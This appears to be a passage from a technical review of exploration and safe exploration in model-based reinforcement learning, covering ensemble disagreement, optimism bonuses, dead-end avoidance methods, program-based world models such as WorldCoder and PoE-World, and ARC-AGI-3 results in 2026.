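The theorem assumes that the agent rules out hypotheses one by one, which neural networks do not do. Young and colleagues therefore tested the idea on three-by-three mazes. They gave each agent every step in one-wall mazes and some steps in two-wall mazes, then tested it on the two-wall mazes. One agent learned only from replay. The other two learned from steps predicted by a network, one agent using single steps and the other using ten at a time. An agent passed if it chose the best action in every square in most of its 30 runs.

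| Recorded steps in the two-wall mazes | Replay | Model, one step | Model, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Those on the path to the goal | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Those from the farthest square | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| None | Failed | Failed | Failed |

In the second row, the replay agent had seen that moving right from one square led towards the goal, but had no record of the other actions there. Moving right from that square was a poor choice in every single-wall maze, and Young and colleagues had predicted that the agent would treat it as a poor choice in the second row too. The models could predict the outcomes of the unrecorded actions. All the agents failed in the last row because none had practised in a two-wall maze, as imagined steps started from recorded states.

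Nobody had programmed the network to treat each wall separately, yet it predicted the agent's position almost perfectly. But it learned from an unusually good sample, which included a wall in every possible square and every action. An agent that chooses its own trials may leave out some that it needs to learn accurate predictions.

Young and colleagues then let agents collect their own data, in 30 runs per setting. A simple network model clearly beat replay in randomly generated mazes and in a grid of buttons that all had to be switched on, once the problems were complex enough. The advantage was larger with 100,000 real steps than with a million. An open grid where the agent's position was the only information had no structure to learn, and there the model did worse than replay as the grid grew.

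In the third structured problem, each action sends a signal up one of $n$ pipes, and the agent earns a reward only when signals reach the ends of all the pipes at once. With nine pipes, random actions achieve this about once in 387 million attempts. On some of the harder versions, agents with learned models did better than an agent with a perfect model. The learned models wrongly predicted a partial reward when only some of the signals arrived, which led the agents towards the full solution step by step. Models trained for an intermediate time helped most, because further training removed the error.

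This optimistic mistake was useful because a wrong sequence of signals did no damage. The imagined gaps in walls that Danihelka's agents tested were also useful optimistic mistakes.

### Disagreement instead of counts

An agent with a neural model still needs to know what it has yet to learn. Visit counts help little when states are continuous measurements, because the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice. A common replacement is an ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks make similar predictions where there is plenty of data, because they have all been trained to fit it, but their predictions can differ elsewhere. Their disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would reduce.

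Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a form of disagreement that leaves out ordinary randomness. For $M$ networks that predict next-state distributions $p_1, \dots, p_M$, it is

$$H\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(s' \mid s,a)\right] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big[p_m(s' \mid s,a)\big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. It is 0 bits for an outcome that is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the separate predictions. The table applies the formula to two networks that predict whether "east" will work on the ice.

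| Network 1 | Network 2 | Entropy of the average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.72 bits | 0 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.72 bits | 0.24 bits |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same average prediction. In the first row, both networks model the uncertainty as coming from the ice, so another trial would teach the robot little. In the second, at least one network must be wrong, and another trial would help to show which. Caron and colleagues show that if the ensemble fairly represents what the agent should believe, disagreement equals the expected information gain, the amount by which the next trial should reduce uncertainty about the dynamics.

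An agent that earns a bonus for prediction error can get stuck on anything random. The standard example is a television showing noise, which never becomes predictable. Caron and colleagues proved that a bonus for information gain, by contrast, fades to zero as data accumulates, so the agent ends up pursuing only the real reward. The proof assumes that the agent's initial beliefs do not rule out the true dynamics.

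The bonus may fade slowly. Bonuses based on visit counts usually shrink as the inverse square root of the count, so halving one takes four times as many trials of the same state-action pair. For one type of statistical model, Caron and colleagues derive a rate of $n^{-1/(2+d/\alpha)}$ after $n$ trials, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $\alpha$ measures how smooth the dynamics are. With ten dimensions and $\alpha = 2$, halving this value takes 128 times as much data. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the first applies to a single pair and the second to a whole continuous space.

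One test of the disagreement bonus used Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The test added random disturbances that were stronger at high speed and near the bottom. An agent that planned with the disagreement bonus solved the task within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs. The same agent with an entropy bonus, which also rewards plain randomness, succeeded in 8. When the disturbances were equally strong everywhere, the agent succeeded in 17 runs with the disagreement bonus and 10 with the entropy bonus.

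Planning mattered as much as the bonus. In the version of the task with equal disturbances, an agent that received the disagreement bonus only after each real step, and did not plan for it, never succeeded. In a set of continuous mazes, planning without the bonus barely improved performance.

### Paying the agent to be uncertain

Some earlier methods used ensembles without seeking out actions on which the networks disagreed. PETS, which Kurtland Chua and colleagues published in 2018, looks for the plan with the highest average predicted reward across the networks. Averaging makes the choice of plan less dependent on any one network's errors, but it does not steer the agent towards actions that would expose those errors.

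Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, add that reason with a small change. After each run, their agent retrains its model and looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\lVert \sigma(s_t,a_t) \rVert\right]$$

where $\sigma$ is the epistemic uncertainty about a state-action pair and $\lambda$ sets how much the agent values reducing it. It evaluates policies in the average model. With $\lambda = 0$ it only exploits, and with a very large $\lambda$ it only explores.

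This is a gradual form of R-MAX's optimism. The model can be wrong about a policy's reward only to the extent that the policy visits uncertain pairs. Sukhija and colleagues proved that, with a large enough $\lambda$, the bonus more than covers this error for every policy at once, with high probability. The agent's estimate is then never too low, so, as with R-MAX, the chosen policy either does about as well as predicted or visits pairs from which the agent learns. Earlier optimistic methods had to search for the most favourable plausible model together with the policy. In the researchers' tests on two small problems, one of these methods took about three times as much computing time as the bonus method.

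Over $N$ runs, the total reward lost compared with the best policy grows no faster than about $\Gamma_N^{3/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $\Gamma_N$ measures how hard the dynamics are to learn, so for many smooth kinds of dynamics the average loss per run approaches zero. The theorem assumes that the true dynamics belong to a known class of smooth functions, and its main version also assumes that the agent is restarted after each run. The experiments used neural networks, for which these conditions are difficult to check, and tuned $\lambda$ automatically instead of calculating it.

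The optimism bonus helped most where rewards were rare. The researchers added it to Dreamer, an agent that learns from images and trains in its own model. It made little difference on most tasks, but in the Atari game Venture, Dreamer scored only with the bonus. In two other tasks, the researchers penalised large movements. Dreamer failed at both without the bonus and received far more reward with it.

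They also taught a radio-controlled car to drift into a parking space, using 20 real runs and a reward that the car received only near the goal. The version with the bonus learned the manoeuvre, while the version without it succeeded in one of five attempts and in the other four learned to stay where it started. Five attempts are enough to show that under-exploration happens in a physical machine, but not to measure how often.

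Trying an uncertain action is a reasonable risk for a car in an empty room. On the robot's floor, "north" from the ice is worth only 0.19 more than "east". If the robot's estimate is certain for "north" but not for "east", an uncertainty bonus above 0.19 makes it step east despite the pit, because the bonus doesn't account for whether the robot can recover from the outcome.

### Exploring more widely to generalise better

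Exploration also affects how well an agent generalises. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, using the newer sense of generalisation, which is to environments the agent has not trained in.

Their simplest example is a cross-shaped grid with the goal in the middle. Each of the four training layouts has a different background colour and starts the agent at the end of a different arm. If the agent follows only the shortest route, it always goes down on one colour and left on another, so it can succeed by learning a rule about colours. That rule is useless on a white background. An agent that also wanders to the other arms during training sees every position against every colour, and is more likely to learn that only the position matters. In the experiment, an agent trained to explore first succeeded on the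 white layout, while an ordinary agent failed there despite mastering all four training layouts.

Explore-Go begins each training run with a random number of steps chosen only to find new states, regardless of reward. The main agent then starts learning from wherever those steps end. It does not train on the exploratory steps.

The researchers trained agents on 200 layouts of a four-room grid and tested them on 200 others. Explore-Go improved the results of two learning algorithms. An agent that kept exploring throughout training tried a larger share of the state-action pairs than Explore-Go, but it did worse on new layouts and its value estimates were less accurate. The researchers conclude that variety and accuracy both matter, but acknowledge that the experiment does not completely separate them.

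All these agents were model-free, so the result is about learned policies and values. It probably carries over to transition models, since a model that has seen ice only at the end of one route could confuse the effect of the ice with the effect of the location. But the exploratory steps ignore danger as well as reward, and in an environment with dead ends, the agent could learn nothing useful from many of the extra starting points. The method therefore suits a simulator better than a real robot.

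### Plans that depend on the model's mistakes

A planner compares many plans and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. A plan can rank first because it is good or because its predicted reward is too high, so the search favours states where the model overestimates reward.

If every plan is really worth 0.5, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of the model's estimates for ten plans will average 0.65. That average rises to 0.75 for 100 plans and 0.82 for 1,000. Searching more plans therefore increases the overestimate, even though the model is no less accurate.

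Long plans make the problem worse because the model predicts from its own predictions. If each predicted step is accurate 95 per cent of the time, only about 60 per cent of ten-step predictions are accurate throughout. A small error may also take the prediction into states that the agent has never visited, where the network has no data to constrain its predictions.

An agent can correct its model by following a plan that the model overrates, but if it reaches a dead end along the way, it can't benefit from the correction unless someone restarts it.

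An ensemble reduces errors that differ from one network to the next. In the example above, averaging five networks with independent errors would lower the apparent value of the best of 100 plans from 0.75 to 0.61. Averaging does not reduce errors that all the networks share, so the planner can still exploit them.

### When all the networks are wrong together

The last row of the ice table shows such an error. Both networks predict that "east" is certain to work, so their disagreement is zero, as it would be if they were right.

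This would happen if ice and level floor looked the same through the robot's camera. Every network would receive the same input for both and, after enough successful moves on ordinary squares, would make the same prediction for the ice. An agent like SOMBRL's would then receive almost no bonus for trying it. Even if the robot slid, the networks might still agree, since they could all treat slides as ordinary noise that occurs on level floor in general.

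A better camera would help, but it would not guarantee that the networks disagree. The networks in an ensemble usually have the same design and learn from the same trials. Thomas and colleagues attribute the differences between theirs to the random starting weights and the order in which each network processes the data. Disagreement reveals errors that depend on these two factors. If networks of this design all tend to ignore a patch of unfamiliar colour, they will all ignore the ice and so will not disagree about it.

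The theorems exclude this case by assumption. Caron and colleagues assume that the true dynamics are among those the agent considers possible, and Sukhija and colleagues assume that the dynamics belong to a known class. KWIK learners required the same in 2008. A neural network can represent far more kinds of dynamics than the rules used then, so the condition is easier to meet, but it can't represent a difference that is missing from its inputs.

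### Imagining a crash before it happens

SOMBRL's agent seeks out uncertainty, but an agent can also treat it as a warning. Thomas and colleagues designed a method in which the agent predicts short stretches of the future and penalises those that end in an accident. The engineer specifies only the safety violations, and the agent has to find the states that inevitably lead to them.

The method requires that a violation follow any irrecoverable state within a horizon of $H^*$ steps, whatever the agent does. For a car that is going too fast to stop in time, this horizon is at most the time it would take to brake to a standstill. An agent that looks at least $H^*$ steps ahead can recognise every irrecoverable state by the violation that follows. The method would not detect a dead end that leads to no violation, such as a room with no exit.

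Once the agent violates safety, the model gives it a reward of $-C$ on every later step, forever. The penalty has to be large enough that no reward collected on the way to an accident can make up for it:

1. An unsafe action can earn at most the maximum reward $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps, and then $-C$ on every step.
2. A safe action allows the agent to stay safe forever, and so to earn at least the minimum reward $r_{\min}$ on every step.
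3. Comparing the two discounted totals shows that the safe action is always worth more if

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

For rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a horizon of 10 steps, the penalty $C$ only has to exceed 0.11, because the agent incurs it forever. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a horizon of 100 steps, $C$ has to exceed 37,000, because discounting gives such a distant accident almost no weight.

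This result assumes that the agent knows the dynamics. When the agent has to learn them, Thomas and colleagues have its model predict a set of possible next states and its planner plan for the worst of them. They call the model calibrated if the true next state is always in the set. They proved that a planner with a calibrated model chooses a safe action whenever some action is worth at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ even in the worst case. Far from the agent's experience, a calibrated model may have to predict a set so large that no action meets this condition, and the theorem then does not guarantee a safe choice. If every network leaves out the slope, the model is not calibrated and the theorem does not apply.

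The main theory also excludes randomness. In an extension that Thomas and colleagues did not test, a state-action pair is $p$-irrecoverable if the probability of an accident is at least $p$ even with the best later actions. "East" on the ice is 0.2-irrecoverable, while "north" carries no risk.

### What the penalty achieved

The working algorithm, SMBPO, departs from the theory by averaging over the networks instead of assuming the worst, because the researchers found that the worst case was probably too cautious and held back exploration. If one network in five predicted a fall, a worst-case planner would treat the fall as certain, while an averaging planner would give it a weight of about one fifth. Averaging lets the agent learn more, but weakens its protection in the unfamiliar states where only a few networks may predict the danger.

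Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots. Each had to move forward without falling over or, in one case, without its head touching the ground. The agents looked ten steps ahead. Compared with four model-free safety methods, SMBPO earned similar or higher rewards with "a fraction of the violations". The researchers show violations only as curves averaged over five runs. Without a penalty, the same model-based method learned about as quickly but had more violations, so the model alone was not enough to keep the robots safe. A larger penalty reduced violations further but slowed learning.

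SMBPO still had accidents because it begins with random actions and learns about falling partly from its own falls, after which the simulator restarts it. It offers a better trade-off between reward and accidents, but does not come close to the zero violations that ASE, the algorithm for safe exploration by analogy, achieved when its designers supplied correct analogies.

Since these 2021 results, research on imagined futures has moved on to more complex agents, including hierarchical ones, which divide a task into subgoals. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is an example.

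### Learning where the dead ends begin

An agent can also learn the boundary of the dead ends directly, without predicting what happens step by step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trains a task policy to pursue the reward and a recovery policy only to avoid accidents. A third network, the safety critic, estimates the risk of each action. When the estimated risk of the task policy's proposed action is too high, the recovery policy acts instead.

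This design changes one part of an earlier method, Recovery RL. In Recovery RL, the critic estimates how likely an accident is if the task policy continues. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a learner driver who keeps going off narrow roads, decides that narrow roads are dangerous, and never practises on them again. In their method, DEA-RRL, the critic instead estimates how likely an accident is if the recovery policy takes over after the action, like an instructor with a second set of controls. A state then counts as dangerous only if the recovery policy could not prevent an accident, which is the definition of a dead end.

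In an environment without randomness, a perfect critic separates the two kinds of state completely. If every dead end leads to an accident within $H$ steps, and the critic discounts future accidents by a factor $\gamma_s$ per step, then an action that leads into a dead end scores at least $\gamma_s^H$. An action after which the recovery policy can stay safe scores zero. With $\gamma_s = 0.9$ and $H = 10$, the agent could block every action that scores at least $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$.

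Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to reach a target while avoiding marked areas. Entering a marked area counted as a violation and ended the run. The table gives the number of violations during training, with the average reward of the trained policy in brackets. The unconstrained agent took no account of safety.

| | Unconstrained | Recovery RL | DEA-RRL |
|---|---|---|---|
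| Simple robot, fixed layout | 1,642 (2.8) | 311 (2.8) | 119 (2.9) |
| Simple robot, changing layout | 3,330 (17.4) | 92 (7.5) | 86 (20.8) |
| Simple robot, more hazards | 12,375 (12.6) | 408 (1.2) | 236 (14.1) |
| Car | 14,850 (16.7) | 1,006 (1.8) | 786 (15.4) |
| Four-legged robot | 31,450 (17.0) | 546 (7.0) | 706 (7.0) |

On the middle three tasks, Recovery RL avoided most accidents but got much less reward, because its critic kept stopping the agent from exploring places where a more skilled agent would have been safe. DEA-RRL got far more reward on these tasks with fewer accidents. On the four-legged robot, DEA-RRL had more accidents during training than Recovery RL and got the same reward, but its trained policy was safer, with violations in 5 per cent of test runs compared with 22 per cent for Recovery RL.

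The recovery policy and critic from DEA-RRL also worked when attached to an unconstrained agent. With the simple robot and more hazards, the agent alone had safety violations in 75 per cent of 500 test runs. With the recovery policy and critic attached, it had none, and its reward fell from 12.6 to 10.6. The recovery policy took over on 28 per cent of the steps.

These figures leave out the accidents the critic learned from. Before training began, the researchers gave it two million recorded steps, half from an unconstrained agent's training and half from random actions, and kept only the last 100 steps before each violation. If two million is the number left after this selection, the records contain at least 20,000 accidents. SMBPO doesn't need such records, but it does need an engineer to define a violation in a way that it can apply to imagined states. The two methods were tested on different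 tasks, so their accident counts can't be compared directly.

The critic is also a neural network, and it can generalise falsely in the same way as a transition model. If the records contain no slides on ice, the critic cannot learn from them that stepping onto ice is dangerous. To limit this problem, Zhang and colleagues have the critic rate only recorded actions during training. They make an exception for the recovery policy, which can try an unrecorded action when every recorded action in a state leads to an accident, since the unrecorded one may be safe.

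## Object models and models written as programs, 2021 to 2026

Because neural models are hard to inspect, some researchers have returned to explicit models of what actions do, an approach used earlier in relational rule learning and object-oriented MDPs. Neural networks can now recognise the objects, and large language models, trained on huge amounts of text and code, can write the rules.

### Which changes are possible

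*Efficient Exploration and Discriminative World Model Learning with an Object-Centric Abstraction* (GX-Chen, Marino and Fergus, 2025) describes each state as a set of items, each with an identity and an attribute. A potion, for example, may be somewhere in the world, under the player's feet or in the player's inventory. The agent chooses "behaviours" instead of single moves. Each behaviour names an item and the attribute it should have next, such as "potion, in inventory", and a separate low-level policy makes the moves.

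The MEAD agent trains a neural network to estimate the probability that a behaviour will succeed in a given state. It assumes that a behaviour either makes the intended change or leaves everything as it was. Learning this probability is easier than learning to predict the whole next state. When its developers trained both kinds of model on the same small set of expert data, the agent planned better with the simpler one.

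While it explores, MEAD receives no reward for the task. It earns a bonus for choosing behaviour $b$ in state $X$:

$$r(X,b) = \sqrt{\frac{T}{N(X,b) + 0.001\,T}}$$

Here $N(X,b)$ is the number of times it has tried that pair and $T$ is the total number of steps. After 1,000 steps, an untried pair has a bonus of 31.6, a pair with ten trials 9.5 and a pair with 100 trials 3.1. MEAD searches several steps ahead in its partly learned model for sequences that lead to high bonuses. In one test, this search found many more of the possible changes than random exploration did.

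MEAD generalises in its predictions but not in its counts, so it can predict that a new wand will work like an old one and still earn the full bonus for trying it. In REX, the relational explorer, experience with one object could make an untried pair count as known. Counting pairs separately protects MEAD against stopping exploration too early, although the number of pairs to try grows quickly with the number of items.

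GX-Chen and colleagues tested MEAD on 2D crafting games, in which the agent makes objects in stages, and on MiniHack, a set of hard exploration problems based on the game NetHack. They gave the other methods the same items and behaviours. MEAD needed about a tenth as much experience as Dreamer-v3, a strong model-based agent. PPO, a standard model-free method, needed around 10 million steps, compared with hundreds of thousands for Dreamer.

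These figures make the approach look slightly better than it is, because the researchers supplied both the item descriptions and the low-level policies in the main MiniHack tests. They showed that an agent can also learn the policies, but the training curves for that learning extend to about 20 million frames. Learning the descriptions took 100,000 labelled examples.

In a test of transfer, MEAD practised for 200,000 frames with items that freeze monsters, then received items that make the player levitate. It did reasonably well before any practice with the new items and improved with practice. The network had grouped the unfamiliar items by their attributes, so it treated a potion underfoot much like a wand underfoot. Dreamer, after practising with an exploration bonus, learned the new tasks more slowly than it did from scratch. On a harder level that required both kinds of item in the right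 order, MEAD did not succeed without practice, but it learned to succeed most of the time. The other methods never found the solution.

MEAD's assumption about failure is a problem where there are dead ends. On the robot's floor, it would learn that "east" on the ice works four times in five, and assume that the robot otherwise stays put. It chooses the route on which every move is most likely to succeed the first time. Suppose each of the three moves on the detour worked nine times in ten and otherwise left the robot where it was. The detour would score 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 and the ice 0.8, so MEAD would cross the ice, even though after a failed move on the detour the robot could simply try again. GX-Chen and colleagues found that replanning copes well with unexpected changes, but replanning can't help a robot that is already on the slope.

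### WorldCoder: a program that has to fit

In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) had a language model write the transition model as a Python program. A person can read the program, unlike a neural network's weights. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a 2026 survey, points out that such models can also be rerun and checked independently of the language model that wrote them.

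WorldCoder works in deterministic environments whose states are lists of objects:

1. The agent takes at least ten actions, at random, and records what happens.
2. The language model, GPT-4, reads a sample of the records and writes two functions, one for what actions do and one for rewards.
3. The system runs the program on every recorded step. If any prediction is wrong, it shows GPT-4 the failures and asks for a repair.
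4. A planner looks for a route to a reward in the program, starting from the first state of the episode. If there is no such route, GPT-4 has to revise the program even if it fits all the records.
5. The agent follows the planner's advice, apart from 5 per cent random actions, and goes back to step 3 when a prediction fails.

Step 4 is a new form of optimism. R-MAX assumes that every unknown state-action pair gives the maximum reward, while WorldCoder requires only that its model contain some route to a reward. Suppose the agent must open a door with a key it has never found. GPT-4 may write a program that rewards touching the key. The environment gives no such reward, but pursuing it leads the agent to the key.

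Tang and colleagues proved that, if the true rules are among the programs under consideration, the agent reaches its goal within

$$D\,(K+1)$$

actions. $D$ is the length of the longest shortest route between any two states. $K$ is the size of the largest set of observations in which no observation follows from the others, so it measures how much the agent has to find out. On the combination lock with 100 states and four actions, and with known rewards, $K$ is about 400 if every state-action pair may behave differently, which gives a bound of about 40,000 actions. If each action has the same effect everywhere, $K$ is 4 and the bound is about 500.

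WorldCoder learns quickly because GPT-4 tends to write plausible rules first. The theorem does not explain this speed. Python can express a separate exception for every state, so the set of all Python programs is no smaller than the set of all lookup tables.

### What the language model already knows

In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, WorldCoder built its model, a program, from the first 50 actions. The program also worked on levels with more boxes. Deep reinforcement learning took over a million steps to learn levels with two boxes.

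Tang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's training data almost certainly included text about Sokoban. But an agent that used GPT-4 to reason about each move, without building a model, solved only 15 per cent of basic levels. They also added a pair of teleporters to the game that stop working when a box blocks one of them. WorldCoder learned this rule and used the teleporters to finish levels faster.

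The optimism requirement made little difference to WorldCoder in Sokoban, where random play already earns rewards. In Minigrid, a set of small worlds with keys and doors, WorldCoder needed it to solve the harder tasks from scratch. In AlfWorld, a simulated household, the agent earned no reward without the requirement, but with it typically found its first reward after about 20 exploratory steps.

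The AlfWorld runs also produced programs that fitted the evidence but were wrong. The programs needed small corrections after the first successes, when later episodes showed that the robot can't take an object out of a closed container or pick something up while it is holding something else. The earlier programs had passed every check because the agent had not yet tried these cases.

### PoE-World: many small programs

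A single program becomes hard to write as the environment gets more complicated. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, split it into hundreds of short ones, each covering one regularity, such as "touching a skull kills the player". The model multiplies their predictions:

$$p(o_{t+1} \mid \text{history}) \;\propto\; \prod_i p_i(o_{t+1} \mid \text{history})^{\theta_i}$$

Here $o_{t+1}$ is the next observation, $p_i$ the prediction of program $i$ and $\theta_i$ its weight. Suppose one program predicts that pressing "left" moves the player left, and another that a player beside a wall stays put. Each gives its own prediction a probability of 0.9 and the alternative 0.1. With weights of 1 for the first program and 2 for the second, moving scores 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009 and staying scores 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081, so the model assigns staying a probability of 90 per cent. Away from walls,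 the second program spreads its prediction evenly and has no effect. An exception can therefore override a general rule without changing the rule itself.

The agent starts with a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames. A language model writes programs to explain short stretches of it, an optimiser fits the programs' weights to all the data, and the system deletes programs with low weights. The system repeats this as the agent plays, for at most 3,000 steps.

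The probabilities represent randomness and rough approximation. Unlike disagreement in an ensemble, they do not measure what the agent has yet to learn, and the agent does not use them to explore. Piriyakulkij and colleagues say that they did not attempt efficient exploration. They rely on the demonstration to show how the game works.

They tested the system on two Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, which is known to be hard to explore, it was the only method to collect the key and score points. PPO had scored nothing after 20 million steps. The system also collected the key on a rearranged map without a new demonstration. But in a closer test of the planner, only five of nine attempts succeeded on the original map and four of nine on the rearranged one. In Pong, the system lost by an average of 12 points, compared with 17 for WorldCoder. PPO overtook it after more than a million steps.

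WorldCoder's program for Montezuma's Revenge let the player fly around the map and fire bullets, which do not exist in the game. This failure differed from the one in AlfWorld because the program did not fit even the demonstration, where it predicted only about 75 per cent of the moving objects' attributes correctly. PoE-World predicted 93 per cent correctly, and its program had more than 4,000 lines of code, compared with 100 or fewer for WorldCoder's.

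### A box in the corner

In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there, and the level is lost unless the corner is a target. A planner with a correct program can predict this if it searches far enough. If the program is wrong about boxes and walls, the agent may discover the error only after the box is stuck.

WorldCoder's optimism does not prevent such a mistake. It rejects programs that offer no route to the goal, but does not compare the remaining programs by how much harm would follow if they were wrong. The theorem doesn't help either, because no route leads from a stuck box back to the starting position, which makes $D$ infinite unless a restart counts as a route.

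How often this happened is unknown. Tang and colleagues measured the number of levels the agent solved, the reward it earned and the steps it took, but didn't count the boxes it lost. Piriyakulkij and colleagues reported scores, prediction accuracy and planning successes, but not how often the player died while the agent was correcting its model.

Newer systems have returned to exploration. According to *RoleWorld* (2026), OPINE-World chooses what to explore by measuring how adequate its object types are. This is meant to fix REX's weakness, which was that it could treat a wrong grouping as settled. RoleWorld itself lets an object play several roles and works out which ones apply in a new environment, but keeps the rules for each role fixed.

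### ARC-AGI-3

The current test of efficient exploration is ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet (2026) introduced in March. It consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning, then use this knowledge on harder levels. People can solve all the games.

A level's score depends on the number of actions the AI takes, $a$, and a human baseline, $h$:

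$$\text{score} = \min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Time spent thinking does not affect the score, and later levels count for more. A mistake lowers the score only if it leads to extra actions or unfinished levels, so there is no separate penalty for irreversible errors.

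At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave it as the median among players who completed the level. The median is easier to match, so the earliest and latest scores may not be strictly comparable, but the change is far too small to explain the rise in scores. The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

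| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Provider's setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider's setup also preserves its reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The difference in performance between the two setups suggests that much of what looked like poor exploration was forgetting. With its provider's setup, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average.

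Earlier models had made false generalisations, a familiar failure in this field. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists "True Local Effect, False World Model" among three common failures in 160 replays. A model could be right about what an action had just done but wrong about how the game worked.

GPT-6 Astra wrote compact symbolic notes on each game's objects and rules. When ARC Prize let it run code, the model built simulators and planners for individual games, and a tool that checked its predictions against what happened. It did this without being told to follow a loop like WorldCoder's. Some outside developers do prescribe a similar loop. For example, Retrodict, an entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, requires each proposed rule to account for the recorded history before the agent uses another action on it.

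Prior knowledge can mislead these models as well as help them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. On a puzzle built from common mechanics, Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8. This pattern would be expected if the model had carried over rules from games in its training data, but two games are weak evidence.
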